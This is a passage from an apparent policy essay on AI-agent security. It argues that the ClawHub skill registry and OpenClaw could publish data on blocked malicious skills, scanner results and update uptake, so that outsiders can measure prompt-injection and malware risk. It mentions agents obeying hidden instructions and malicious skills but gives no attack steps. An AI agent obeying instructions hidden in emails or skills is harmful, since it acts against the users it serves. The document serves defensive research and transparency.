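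Successful prompt injections are even harder to count. The evidence may exist only in the victim's email and the agent's logs, and a company that finds it has little reason to publish it. Since September, EU law has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws to the authorities, but not to the public. Nobody seems to publish how many agents have obeyed a hidden instruction outside a test, or how much money people have lost to malicious skills.

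### Data that would cost little to release

ClawHub could fill many of these gaps by publishing one file a month. For every release it blocked or removed, the file would list a fingerprint, the times of publication and removal, the number of installs and the scanner's version. It would also give the month's total uploads and installs. ClawHub already handles nearly all of this information, so the main work would be checking the file and explaining its definitions.

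The registry also has better evidence than it has released. Koc and colleagues wrote that people had independently confirmed some skills in their dataset as malicious, but the first version omits those labels because the researchers wanted to publish quickly. Outsiders could use the labels to measure how many confirmed attacks each scanner misses. The researchers also recommended that later versions record which scanner and model produced each result, and when.

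Attackers could learn something from such a file, but they can already see whether ClawHub published their uploads. ClawHub could limit what they learn by releasing the file a month late and omitting the exact rule that caught each skill. It could also leave out publishers' names so a false alarm wouldn't harm an honest developer's reputation.

OpenClaw could publish anonymous daily counts of the versions reported in its update checks. Outsiders could then see within weeks whether users were getting a security fix.

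Access to ClawHub's data has recently worsened. Xiong and Zhang report that the public archive of its skill files became inaccessible between March and June, and that ClawHub stopped supplying the text of users' comments. Reopening the archive would need some care because it contains malware. But researchers could then run the same scanner on the skills from February and December, which would be the fairest way to find out whether the share of malicious skills has fallen.
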